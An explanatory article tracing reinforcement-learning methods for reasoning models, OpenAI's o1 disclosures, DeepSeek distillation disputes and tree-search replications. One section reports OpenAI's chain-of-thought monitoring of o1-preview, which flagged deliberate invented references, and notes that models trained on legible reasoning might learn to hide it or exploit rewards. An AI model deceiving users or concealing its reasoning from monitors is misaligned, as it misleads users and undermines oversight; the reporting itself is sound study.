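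VinePPO keeps PPO but replaces the value network's predictions with estimates from sampled continuations. The model writes several continuations from the end of a step, and the value at that point is the share that reach the correct answer. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If two of eight continuations from before a step reach 77, and six of eight from after it do, every token in the step gets an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. A step that doesn't change the value gets zero, even in a response that ends correctly. Math-Shepherd had used similar continuations to label training data for a reward model, whereas VinePPO calculates advantages directly from continuations written by the current policy, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

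Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two base models, DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B, after fine-tuning each on the solutions in GSM8K or MATH. Every method used 64 responses per training question. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and a filtering method, and it matched their best results in as little as a third of the time. At the same accuracy on the training questions, VinePPO was also more accurate on new ones. The Tülu 3 team later named VinePPO as the earlier work that had used rewards for checked answers in mathematics, although ReFT had done so nine months earlier.

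These results show that giving every token equal credit makes training less effective. But VinePPO's solution requires much more computation when responses get long. At eight continuations per step, a response with 100 steps would need about 800 extra continuations, and R1's responses can run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek kept GRPO's uniform credit for R1.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a direct comparison of PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any token. The result depended on one setting of PPO, λ. PPO commonly computes the advantage of token t as

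A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

where δ_t is the reward received at token t plus the change in the value network's prediction from before that token to after it. (This leaves out a further discount on later rewards, which work on language models often sets to have no effect.) If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t is simply the final reward minus the prediction at token t. If λ is 0.95, a term 100 tokens later counts for only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The final reward then has almost no direct effect on the early part of a response, which learns mainly from the value network's predictions. VinePPO's tests suggest that these are a poor guide.

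PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its λ setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly matched it when λ was 1.0. GRPO therefore took less compute and was easier to set up, but R1's training probably did not depend on it. The comparison covers one small model and one benchmark, so the gap could be larger at R1's scale. Later variants of PPO tried to fix the same weakness. According to the survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), VC-PPO and VAPO compute advantages separately for the policy and the value network, so that the reward signal fades less over long reasoning.

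### Training a model to correct itself

R1-Zero became known for stopping partway through a solution and reconsidering it. Four months earlier, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had trained a simpler form of this behavior at Google DeepMind. Their model solved a problem, received a standard instruction saying there might be an error, and wrote a second solution without being told whether the first was right.

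Without training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of MATH problems on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, because it spoiled far more correct solutions than it repaired. Training it in the style of STaR, using only attempts that turned a wrong answer into a right one, did not help. The model then solved 55.4% on the first attempt and 41.2% on the second. When the researchers added examples in which both attempts were correct, the model learned to leave its answers nearly unchanged, and the second attempt scored 0.4 points higher than the first. Part of the problem was that filtering taught the model to repair a fixed set of old solutions. As training went on, it got better at correcting mistakes in those solutions and worse at correcting mistakes in its own new ones.

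Fresh samples address that problem, but under ordinary reinforcement learning on the final answer, the model could earn the reward by making its first attempt as good as possible and then changing little or nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages with REINFORCE, an answer check and a KL penalty. In the first stage, they rewarded correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

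With this method, called SCoRe, the model's second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. The original model's second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than its first, and the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these two results. Most of the gain therefore comes from the model no longer changing correct answers to wrong ones.

SCoRe makes R1-Zero's result more surprising. Kumar and colleagues had evidence that rewarding correct answers was not enough to teach correction, and they had to design a special first stage and a reward bonus. R1-Zero was trained without either, and without an instruction to look for errors. But the tasks differed in an important way, because SCoRe's model had to finish an answer before revising it, whereas R1-Zero could correct a problem in the middle of its reasoning and was rewarded only for its final answer.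 DeepSeek cites SCoRe as one of several methods that train models to refine their own output.

### Why the responses stayed short

ReFT and DeepSeekMath both limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so a model that tried several approaches at length would have reached the limit. Most of this work also used grade-school problems that take only a few steps, and a model that already solves such a problem in 150 tokens gains nothing from a 5,000-token response.

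The models had also learned from short solutions before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them learns to do the same. The KL penalty discourages it from moving away from that style. DeepSeekMath gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, and the other teams used similar values. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model drift much further from its starting point.

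In PPO, the penalty can also discourage long responses, because PPO subtracts it at every token. If the penalty averages 0.001 per token, a 200-token solution loses 0.2, but a 5,000-token solution loses 5, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens, so the total does not grow with length. This may have been a bigger advantage for long reasoning than GRPO's memory savings, though DeepSeek says only that PPO's penalty may limit response length.

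The number of attempts seems a less likely explanation. ReFT passed over its roughly 7,500 GSM8K questions 300 times, which is more than two million responses even at one per question, and it still produced ordinary solutions to ordinary problems. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million responses, in 10,400 steps of 512. The gap is larger for Havrilla's PPO runs, which reached their best accuracy after about 60,000 responses.

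Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful gains on AIME, a difficult American high school math competition. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Only models with 32 billion or more parameters improved. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

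In another experiment, DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. A 7B model could therefore benefit after all, at least when its developers had trained it heavily on mathematics. Because Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1, it could not have learned long reasoning from text that o1 had written. With a suitable base model, harder problems and a high enough limit on response length, the methods of early 2024 might have produced something like R1-Zero sooner.

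## What OpenAI o1 showed and what it disclosed

OpenAI was the first company to show that a language model could learn to reason at length through large-scale reinforcement learning. On September 12, 2024, it released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, and announced the results in a blog post, *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The post showed what such training could achieve but disclosed very little about how to do it.

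### Scores on competition problems and science questions

OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, but had reported its scores in September, alongside those of o1-preview and GPT-4o, its earlier general model. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Codeforces is a site that runs programming contests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
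| AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile among human competitors) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |

With one answer per problem, o1 solved about 11 of the 15 problems on the AIME. GPT-4o solved fewer than two; OpenAI's post gives its score as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the results table. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each problem and picked one with a learned scoring function, o1 solved 13.9 problems on average, which would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States.

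OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions, and o1 became the first model to beat them. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in every respect. o1 improved on GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology.

OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system wrote many programs for each problem and submitted 50, chosen using public tests, tests written by a model and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile of contestants. Choosing the 50 at random would have given 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could therefore write correct programs even for problems it rarely solved.

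### Accuracy rising with computation

Two plots in the post probably mattered more to competitors than any single score. One shows o1's accuracy on the AIME, with one answer per problem, rising with the computation used for reinforcement learning. The other shows it rising with the computation used for thinking before an answer. The computation axis is logarithmic, so a steady rise means that each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computation as the one before, but also that the gains have not yet stopped.

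The plot of thinking time attracted more attention than the training plot. The day after R1's release, Lambert argued in the Interconnects newsletter post *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that the training plot was the more fundamental result. A developer can force almost any model to use more computation at answer time, for example by wrapping it in a search procedure. It is harder to show that continued reinforcement learning keeps making the model itself better. DeepSeekMath and ReFT had reported gains from reinforcement learning, but their results did not similarly show what a much larger run would bring.

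### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI gave a little more information in the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a safety report that OpenAI (2024) published on the same day. Even with both documents, another company would have lacked most of what it needed to repeat the training:

- OpenAI mentioned a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but gave no name or formula for it.
- It did not explain how it computed the reward, or whether a fixed check, a person or another model judged the responses.
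- It described the pretraining data only in broad categories, such as web data, scientific literature, paywalled material from partners and datasets made in-house. It did not describe the problems used for reinforcement learning.
- It did not identify the base model or give its size.
- It showed users a summary of the chain of thought, written by a model, in place of the original.

In its post, OpenAI described the training as "highly data-efficient" but did not say how many examples it used, and the text gives no amounts of computation for the two plots. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's objective, its reward rules and settings such as the number of answers per question (16), but it did not release its training data either.

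### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

OpenAI's main argument for hiding the chain of thought concerned safety. If the chain is legible and reflects how the model actually reaches its answer, developers can read it for warning signs, such as an intention to manipulate the user. OpenAI wrote that this works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so the company could not train the chain to follow its policies or please users. A model trained to write acceptable reasoning might learn to leave out the revealing parts. But a chain without that training may contain material that a company does not want customers to see, so OpenAI hid it.

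OpenAI did use the chains of thought to monitor o1-preview for deception. GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and answers for about 100,000 artificial prompts and flagged 0.8% of them. Nearly half of the flagged cases were what OpenAI called intentional hallucinations, mostly invented references that the model had reason to know it could not verify. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small test set, so the exact rate is uncertain. OpenAI also acknowledged that researchers did not yet know whether a chain of thought accurately reflects a model's thinking.

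OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. The concern about competition seems well founded, because a competitor can fine-tune its own model on a visible chain of thought. DeepSeek later demonstrated this by training several smaller models on R1's reasoning, after which they outperformed their original instruction-tuned versions. OpenAI admitted that hiding the chain had disadvantages, and said it tried to compensate by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer. It also forbade users from trying to extract the hidden text, and those who tried risked losing access to o1.

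### Q*, Strawberry and the question of o1's reward

Before the release, most of what outsiders knew about the project came from leaks. In November 2023, around the time OpenAI's board removed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that researchers had warned the board of a breakthrough. The codename Q* surfaced that month, along with rumors of promising results on math tests. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning technology called Strawberry.

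The link between Strawberry and o1 is fairly secure. The investment firm Sequoia Capital calls the model "o1 (aka Strawberry)" in its introduction to *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast with three of the researchers. The link to Q* rests on leaked information, although Lambert also connects Q* to Strawberry and then to o1 in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI o1*. Neither codename indicates how OpenAI trained the model.

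The researchers' public appearances covered much the same material as the September post. The podcast discusses o1's use of chains of thought and backtracking, and how it benefits from more computation when answering. Three other contributors, Ahmed El-Kishky, Hongyu Ren and Giambattista Parascandolo, gave a talk in October with the same title as the post, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). They described how reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors.

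Outsiders tried to work out what OpenAI had not disclosed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* had made the case for step rewards, and its first author, Lightman, was on the o1 team. This made it reasonable to suspect that o1 used step rewards too, but didn't prove it. *o1 a technical primer* explores four hypotheses for how o1 works, and some groups guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps. According to Lambert, there was also a rumor that OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, as DeepSeek later did with R1-Zero.

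No known source shows that o1 learned only from checked answers, and OpenAI's documents suggest that it did not. In the system card, OpenAI discusses the possibility of its models becoming deceptive by exploiting the reward "during the RLHF alignment step" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The company also taught o1 to reason about its safety rules, a method that OpenAI (2024) calls deliberative alignment in its December update of the card. This seems to conflict with the statement that OpenAI could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, and the September post does not reconcile the two.

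The finished R1 did not learn only from checked answers either, since DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety at the end. It is more useful to compare R1 with the part of o1's training that produced its reasoning, and a few facts are consistent with OpenAI having used checked answers there. People strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in data analysis, programming and mathematics, where many answers are easy to check, but not in some writing-related tasks. OpenAI later offered customers a service called Reinforcement Finetuning, in which programs called graders score the answers. But rewarding individual reasoning steps could also have produced gains concentrated in mathematics, and a service for customers need not work the same way as o1's own training. OpenAI mentioned the learned scoring function only as a way to choose among finished answers, so it doesn't show which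 rewards OpenAI used in training.

### What DeepSeek could learn from the announcement

OpenAI's o1 could have helped DeepSeek in three ways: as proof that the approach works, through hints in what OpenAI published, and through text that OpenAI's models had written.

The proof was valuable because earlier results in mathematics were discouraging. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, and then Havrilla and colleagues, had found that reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. A company with only those results had little reason to train for thousands of steps. After o1, it knew that at least one form of large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought kept improving results as training continued. This may have helped DeepSeek persist when its own models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on the AIME, though it is unclear whether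 those trials came before or after o1.

The timing fits this explanation. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview two months after o1-preview, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI followed in January 2025. But base models were also improving quickly, so several groups might have succeeded at about the same time anyway. Lambert thought that new training recipes rarely give a company a lasting advantage, because the details usually leak or other groups, motivated by seeing that the method works, figure it out themselves.

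The hints in OpenAI's text are harder to assess. OpenAI disclosed that o1's skill came from reinforcement learning, and that the model could recognize its mistakes, simplify difficult steps and switch to another approach when one failed. It hid the chains of thought in the product but published several from o1-preview, which let researchers see what long reasoning looked like. On release day, Willison described the models in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialized extension of prompting a model to think step by step.

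OpenAI wrote that it could not train user preferences onto the chain of thought. Similarly, DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness scored only R1's final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't credit OpenAI with this idea and didn't follow it throughout. Its safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the summary, and another reward favored chains of thought written in a single language.

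OpenAI's post gave little help with the central question of what to reward, and may have been misleading. The only judging methods it described were for selecting among finished answers, and one of them was a learned scoring function. A reader who took this as a clue to the training might have built a reward model, but R1-Zero succeeded without one. Lambert wrote that researchers had been "staring at potentially misleading blog posts" before R1. DeepSeek itself tried process reward models and then dropped them, and it would have had little reason to try them if OpenAI's post had made the training method clear.

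In June 2026, an OpenAI employee started an argument about whether the o1 post had given away too much. The reply was that public work already contained the parts. The publication dates support this for the methods, since the plain answer check, GRPO and training without example solutions were all public by March 2024, six months before OpenAI's post.

The parts were public, but that did not show they were worth a very large training run. No public work before September 2024 had used them to produce long reasoning, and some of it suggested that the gains would be limited. If the post revealed anything important, it was probably the evidence in the two plots. OpenAI could hardly have kept most of this secret while selling the model, since any customer could see how well o1 solved problems and that it took longer to answer. Only the training plot contained something that customers could not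 observe.

### Text written by OpenAI's models

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to train their own models on its models' output, though OpenAI lets business customers distill its models on its platform. In January 2025, days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation. In a more cautious statement in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), it said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

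OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of distillation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. Semafor reported only that he thought theft was "possible" and noted that he offered no further evidence. Engadget also found the complaint rather hypocritical, because OpenAI was facing lawsuits over its own use of copyrighted work.

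OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, so DeepSeek could ordinarily have copied only final answers and short summaries. These could have improved R1's general answers, but they contained few examples of reasoning that runs for thousands of tokens. Someone may have found a way around the restriction, but no public evidence shows that DeepSeek did.

The training methods also limit where text copied from OpenAI's models could have had an effect. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no example responses, so such text would have had to come in mainly through the base model. It could have entered R1 in more ways, because DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples between rounds of reinforcement learning. Some of the examples for general tasks came from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek has not published that data, so outsiders can't rule out that it contained answers from OpenAI's models.

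DeepSeek responded to the allegation in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. In exchanges with the paper's referees, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that the training method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

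In the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek states that it pretrained the base model, V3, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It noticed, however, that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and says V3 may have indirectly gained knowledge from them. It denies intentionally including such text in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* repeats this statement without independently confirming it.

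This kind of exposure was hard for any company to avoid in 2024, because people had been posting chatbot answers online for almost two years. Most of the answers in V3's data probably came from models older than o1, which had been available for only about three months when V3 came out. Those answers could still have contained worked solutions, which may have helped the base model. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates o1, is the best evidence that o1's text was unnecessary. The experiment does not rule out help from OpenAI's earlier models, because Alibaba's pretraining data may have contained their answers too.

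OpenAI made much more specific allegations a year later, but they were mainly about DeepSeek's next models. On February 12, 2026, it sent the US House committee on competition with China a memo, which Bloomberg described in *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, published in The Straits Times. OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that masked where the requests came from. It also said the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and described networks of unauthorized resellers. OpenAI said DeepSeek was using these methods to train R1's successor. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

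Others repeated the original claim about R1 in more definite terms. The think tank FDD wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT (FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026)), although OpenAI's statement to Semafor had referred to indications under review. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as a fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He added that a DeepSeek paper described how the company used external data to improve R1. But DeepSeek's admission about OpenAI-generated text concerns web pages in the base model's data, not distilling OpenAI's models to create R1.

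By then the dispute had grown well beyond R1. In a memo that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation, ASIS International reported. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of the same practice (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A month later, International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on the output of GPT-6 Astra. That model did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1.

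## Attempts to rebuild o1 with tree search in late 2024

OpenAI had shown what o1 could do without explaining how it worked. In the four months between the releases of o1-preview and R1, a popular guess was that o1 used tree search, in which a program explores many possible next steps of a solution and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. Several groups built systems this way, and DeepSeek also tried tree search before abandoning it.

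### Monte Carlo tree search on a math problem

The best-known method of this kind, Monte Carlo tree search, had its breakthrough in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In Go, each branch of the tree is a move. In mathematics, each branch is a reasoning step, such as a sentence or a line of calculation, and a path from the question to a final answer is a complete solution. *SEER* (2025), a paper on writing code, describes four steps, which the program repeats many times:

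1. Start at the question and follow the most promising steps until the tree ends.
2. Have the language model write several possible next steps from there.
3. Estimate the value of a new step, either by letting the model finish the solution or by asking a trained network, called a value model.
4. Pass the result back to every step on the path, updating its average value and its number of visits.

For the earlier question about the sum of the primes below 20, the model might propose two first steps. Step A lists the primes from 2 upward. Step B lists the odd numbers and crosses out those that are not prime, which misses 2 and leads to 75 unless a later step adds the 2 back. A finished solution scores +1 if its answer is 77 and −1 otherwise. Suppose the model has finished ten solutions. Eight began with A and six of those were right, so A's average score is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Two began with B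 and one was right, so B's average is 0.

A has the better average, but B has had only two tries. A common rule, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, therefore adds a bonus for steps with few visits:

score = Q + c · √(ln N_parent / N)

Here Q is the step's average value, N is its number of visits, N_parent is the number of visits to the point before it, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, A scores 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 8) = 1.04 and B scores 0 + √(ln 10 / 2) = 1.07, so the program tries B next. If that attempt ends in 75, B's score drops to 0.56 and the search goes back to A. A variant in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also multiplies the bonus by the probability that the language model assigns to the step, so the search visits unlikely steps less often.

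The example relies on knowing that the answer is 77. For a new question, a trained model, such as a value model or a process reward model, has to replace the known answer.

### Why researchers thought o1 searched

AlphaGo and its successors play better when they search for longer. Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models* notes that this property is very rare in machine learning outside such hybrid systems. OpenAI's plot of accuracy against thinking time suggested that o1 had it too. The post quotes a guess by the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati that o1 worked like an AlphaGo for text. Chains of thought would be the moves, correct answers would count as wins, reinforcement learning would assign credit to the moves, and the model could explore continuations while answering. Apart from the exploration while answering, this describes R1-Zero fairly well.

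A month before o1 appeared, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, measured how much a PaLM 2 model gained on MATH problems from extra computation at answer time. By choosing how to use that computation based on each question's difficulty, they roughly matched a simple baseline with as little as a quarter of the computation. On questions the model already solved some of the time, extra computation could make it more accurate than a model 14 times larger, but it helped very little on the hardest questions.

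Later papers cited this work in support of search guided by a reward model, but its results for tree search were rather discouraging. Snell and colleagues trained a process reward model in the style of Math-Shepherd and compared three ways of using it:

- Best-of-N writes N complete solutions and picks one using the reward model's scores.
- Beam search extends many partial solutions one step at a time and keeps the ones that score highest.
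- Lookahead search does the same, but writes up to three further steps before scoring each one.

They considered lookahead search largely representative of how Monte Carlo tree search would work at answer time. It generally did worse than beam search and best-of-N at the same budget. Beam search was clearly best with a small budget, but often fell below best-of-N as the budget grew toward 256 solutions, probably because a stronger search finds more ways to exploit the judge's errors. Some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps.

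The case for search in o1 can be set out like this:

1. o1 becomes more accurate when it spends more computation on an answer.
2. The way to turn extra computation into accuracy is to generate many candidate steps or solutions and let a judge choose among them.
3. OpenAI had already built a good judge of steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step*.
4. The chains of thought that OpenAI published try an approach, abandon it and return to an earlier point, as a tree search does.
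5. So o1 probably runs a search program over reasoning steps.

The premise about how to turn computation into accuracy is the weak one, because it leaves out the possibility that the model does the searching itself, in one continuous text, with no program choosing the branches.

Snell and colleagues had evidence for this alternative in the same paper. They fine-tuned a model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to revise its own work without tree search. Its accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even past the four it had seen in training. Writing successive revisions was slightly more accurate than writing the same number of independent answers. However, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision.

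Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that o1 searches within its own text. They call the full record of exploration behind a solution a Meta Chain-of-Thought, which textbooks mostly leave out. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, and the published solution shows none of those attempts.

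Their evidence about o1 comes from a benchmark of competition problems. Most models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. The o1 models wrote far more, and their lead mostly grew with the difficulty of the problems. This is consistent with o1 searching inside its chain of thought, although text length alone can't rule out an external program running the search.

### O1 Journey and the turn to distillation

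One of the first attempts to rebuild o1 used tree search only to make training data. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, reported on four weeks of work led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They began by studying eight examples of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published. The math example ran to 18,751 tokens and contained "Wait" 14 times. They thought it resembled a search through a tree of steps, so they tried to produce similar text from real trees:

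1. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMath's 7B base model to write one numbered step at a time, and had it write several possible continuations from each point.
2. They kept only a few continuations at each level. With three continuations per step and a depth of ten, the last level alone would otherwise need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps. Math-Shepherd judged steps on hard problems poorly, so they used OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge.
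3. They traced a path through the tree that went down some wrong branches, explained the mistake and came back to the correct path.
4. They had GPT-4o rewrite the result as a smooth text that still contained the mistakes and corrections.

A model fine-tuned on only 327 of these texts scored 47.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 38.6% when it was fine-tuned on 327 direct solutions from the same trees. A second starting model scored 42.8% and 34.8%, respectively. Including failed attempts therefore seems to help, though GPT-4o's rewriting may account for part of the gain.

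One of the fine-tuned model's solutions shows search inside a single chain. The problem gives the product of 3t² + 5t + a and 4t² + bt − 2 and asks for a + b. The model correctly finds b = 2 but makes an arithmetic slip and gets a = −3.5. Testing this value against the constant term gives 6 = 7. The model then writes "Wait a second", corrects a to −3 and gives the right answer, −1. The failed attempt stays in the text and the model continues from there, whereas a tree search would have needed a second branch and a judge to select it.

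By November the group had turned to an easier method, distillation from o1, which *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes as a cost-effective and reliable source of long reasoning. OpenAI showed only summaries of o1's reasoning, so the researchers prompted o1-mini to expand them, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of ways to reproduce o1. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters trained this way outperformed o1-preview on the AIME. Its teacher, o1-mini, also outperforms o1-preview there, so the result does not mean that the student surpassed its teacher. The group warned that distillation limits a model to its teacher's level and could discourage original research.

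The STILL project at Renmin University of China also began with tree search, guided by a reward model, in November 2024. A month later, it fine-tuned a model on long reasoning examples generated by existing models, including a preview of R1. OpenR, an open-source framework from October 2024, combined process reward models, reinforcement learning and search at answer time.

### Marco-o1 and the problem of a weak judge

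Alibaba's *Marco-o1* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used search both to make training data and to answer questions. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 examples. Only 10,000 came from their own tree search, while 45,000 came from Open-O1, a public collection of long reasoning whose origin is unclear. To answer questions, they ran Monte Carlo tree search and valued each path by the model's average confidence in its tokens. They calculated a token's confidence by dividing its probability by the total probability of the five most likely tokens. For example, if a token had a probability of 0.6 and the top five together had 0.9, its confidence was 0.67.

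They tested the model on MGSM, a set of grade-school problems in several languages.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 84.0% | 76.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| With search over whole steps | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| With search over pieces of 64 tokens | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| With search over pieces of 32 tokens | 87.6% | 82.4% |

Search helped in both languages, but the three versions ranked in opposite orders. Zhao and colleagues blame the confidence score, which made the results quite random, and they draw no conclusion about the best step size. Confidence is a poor guide to correctness, since a model can be sure of a wrong step. A better scoring method could have achieved more, because when the fine-tuned model had eight separate attempts at each English problem, at least one was right for 97.6% of the problems.

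Zhao and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, adding the words "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes! I need to rethink from scratch." after the model's reasoning. The model then solved about half of the difficult problems it had first got wrong. They presented this as an addition to tree search, but it's closer to what R1 does than tree search is.

### rStar-Math's strong results from small models

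The best evidence for tree search came from Microsoft Research Asia in January 2025. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used tree search for both purposes, but with a much better judge. The project built on rStar, which the same laboratory had published in August 2024 as *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024), so this line of work did not start as an imitation of o1.

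They collected 747,000 math problems with known answers and trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one to write steps and one to judge them. Each of the four training rounds worked roughly as follows:

1. The program searches for solutions to each problem, usually completing 16. Every step consists of an explanation and a piece of Python code, and the program discards any step whose code fails to run.
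2. Each finished solution passes +1 or −1 back to its steps, depending on whether the final answer is correct.
3. For each problem, the two correct solutions with the highest average step values become training examples for the step writer.
4. The judge learns from pairs of steps, one with a high value and one with a low value, that usually follow the same earlier text. It learns which step is better, without having to reproduce the exact values.

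From the third round on, the judge also guided the search. The share of Olympiad-level problems with at least one correct solution rose from 21% in the first round to 81% in the last. Guan and colleagues stopped after that round because most of the remaining problems seemed faulty. In a sample of 20 of them, 19 had a wrong recorded answer.

| System | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training | 58.8% | 0.0% |
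| After four rounds, one answer without search | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| The same, with an outcome reward model choosing among full answers | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| The same, with search over 8 solutions (MATH) or 16 (AIME) | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| The same, with search over 64 solutions | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 44.6% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 56.7% |

A 7B model with a 7B judge thus did better than o1-preview on both tests. Roughly half of its AIME score depended on searching at answer time. Search also improved the training data. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on solutions sampled without search and ranked with an outcome reward model, it scored 13.3% on the AIME, compared with 26.7% when they fine-tuned it on solutions found by search.

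In the first round, the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote the solutions, and GPT-4 helped create new problems, so the abstract's claim that the result was achieved without distillation from superior models needs some qualification. However, the final 7B model outperformed DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even without search, scoring 78.4% against 75.3% on MATH and twice as high on AIME, so it can't have reached that level just by copying its first teacher.

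### DeepSeek's failed attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* describes DeepSeek's own trial of tree search alongside its failed process reward models. Inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the researchers wanted a model that could use more computation when answering. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps, guided by a value model they had already trained. They trained both the policy and the value model on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process.

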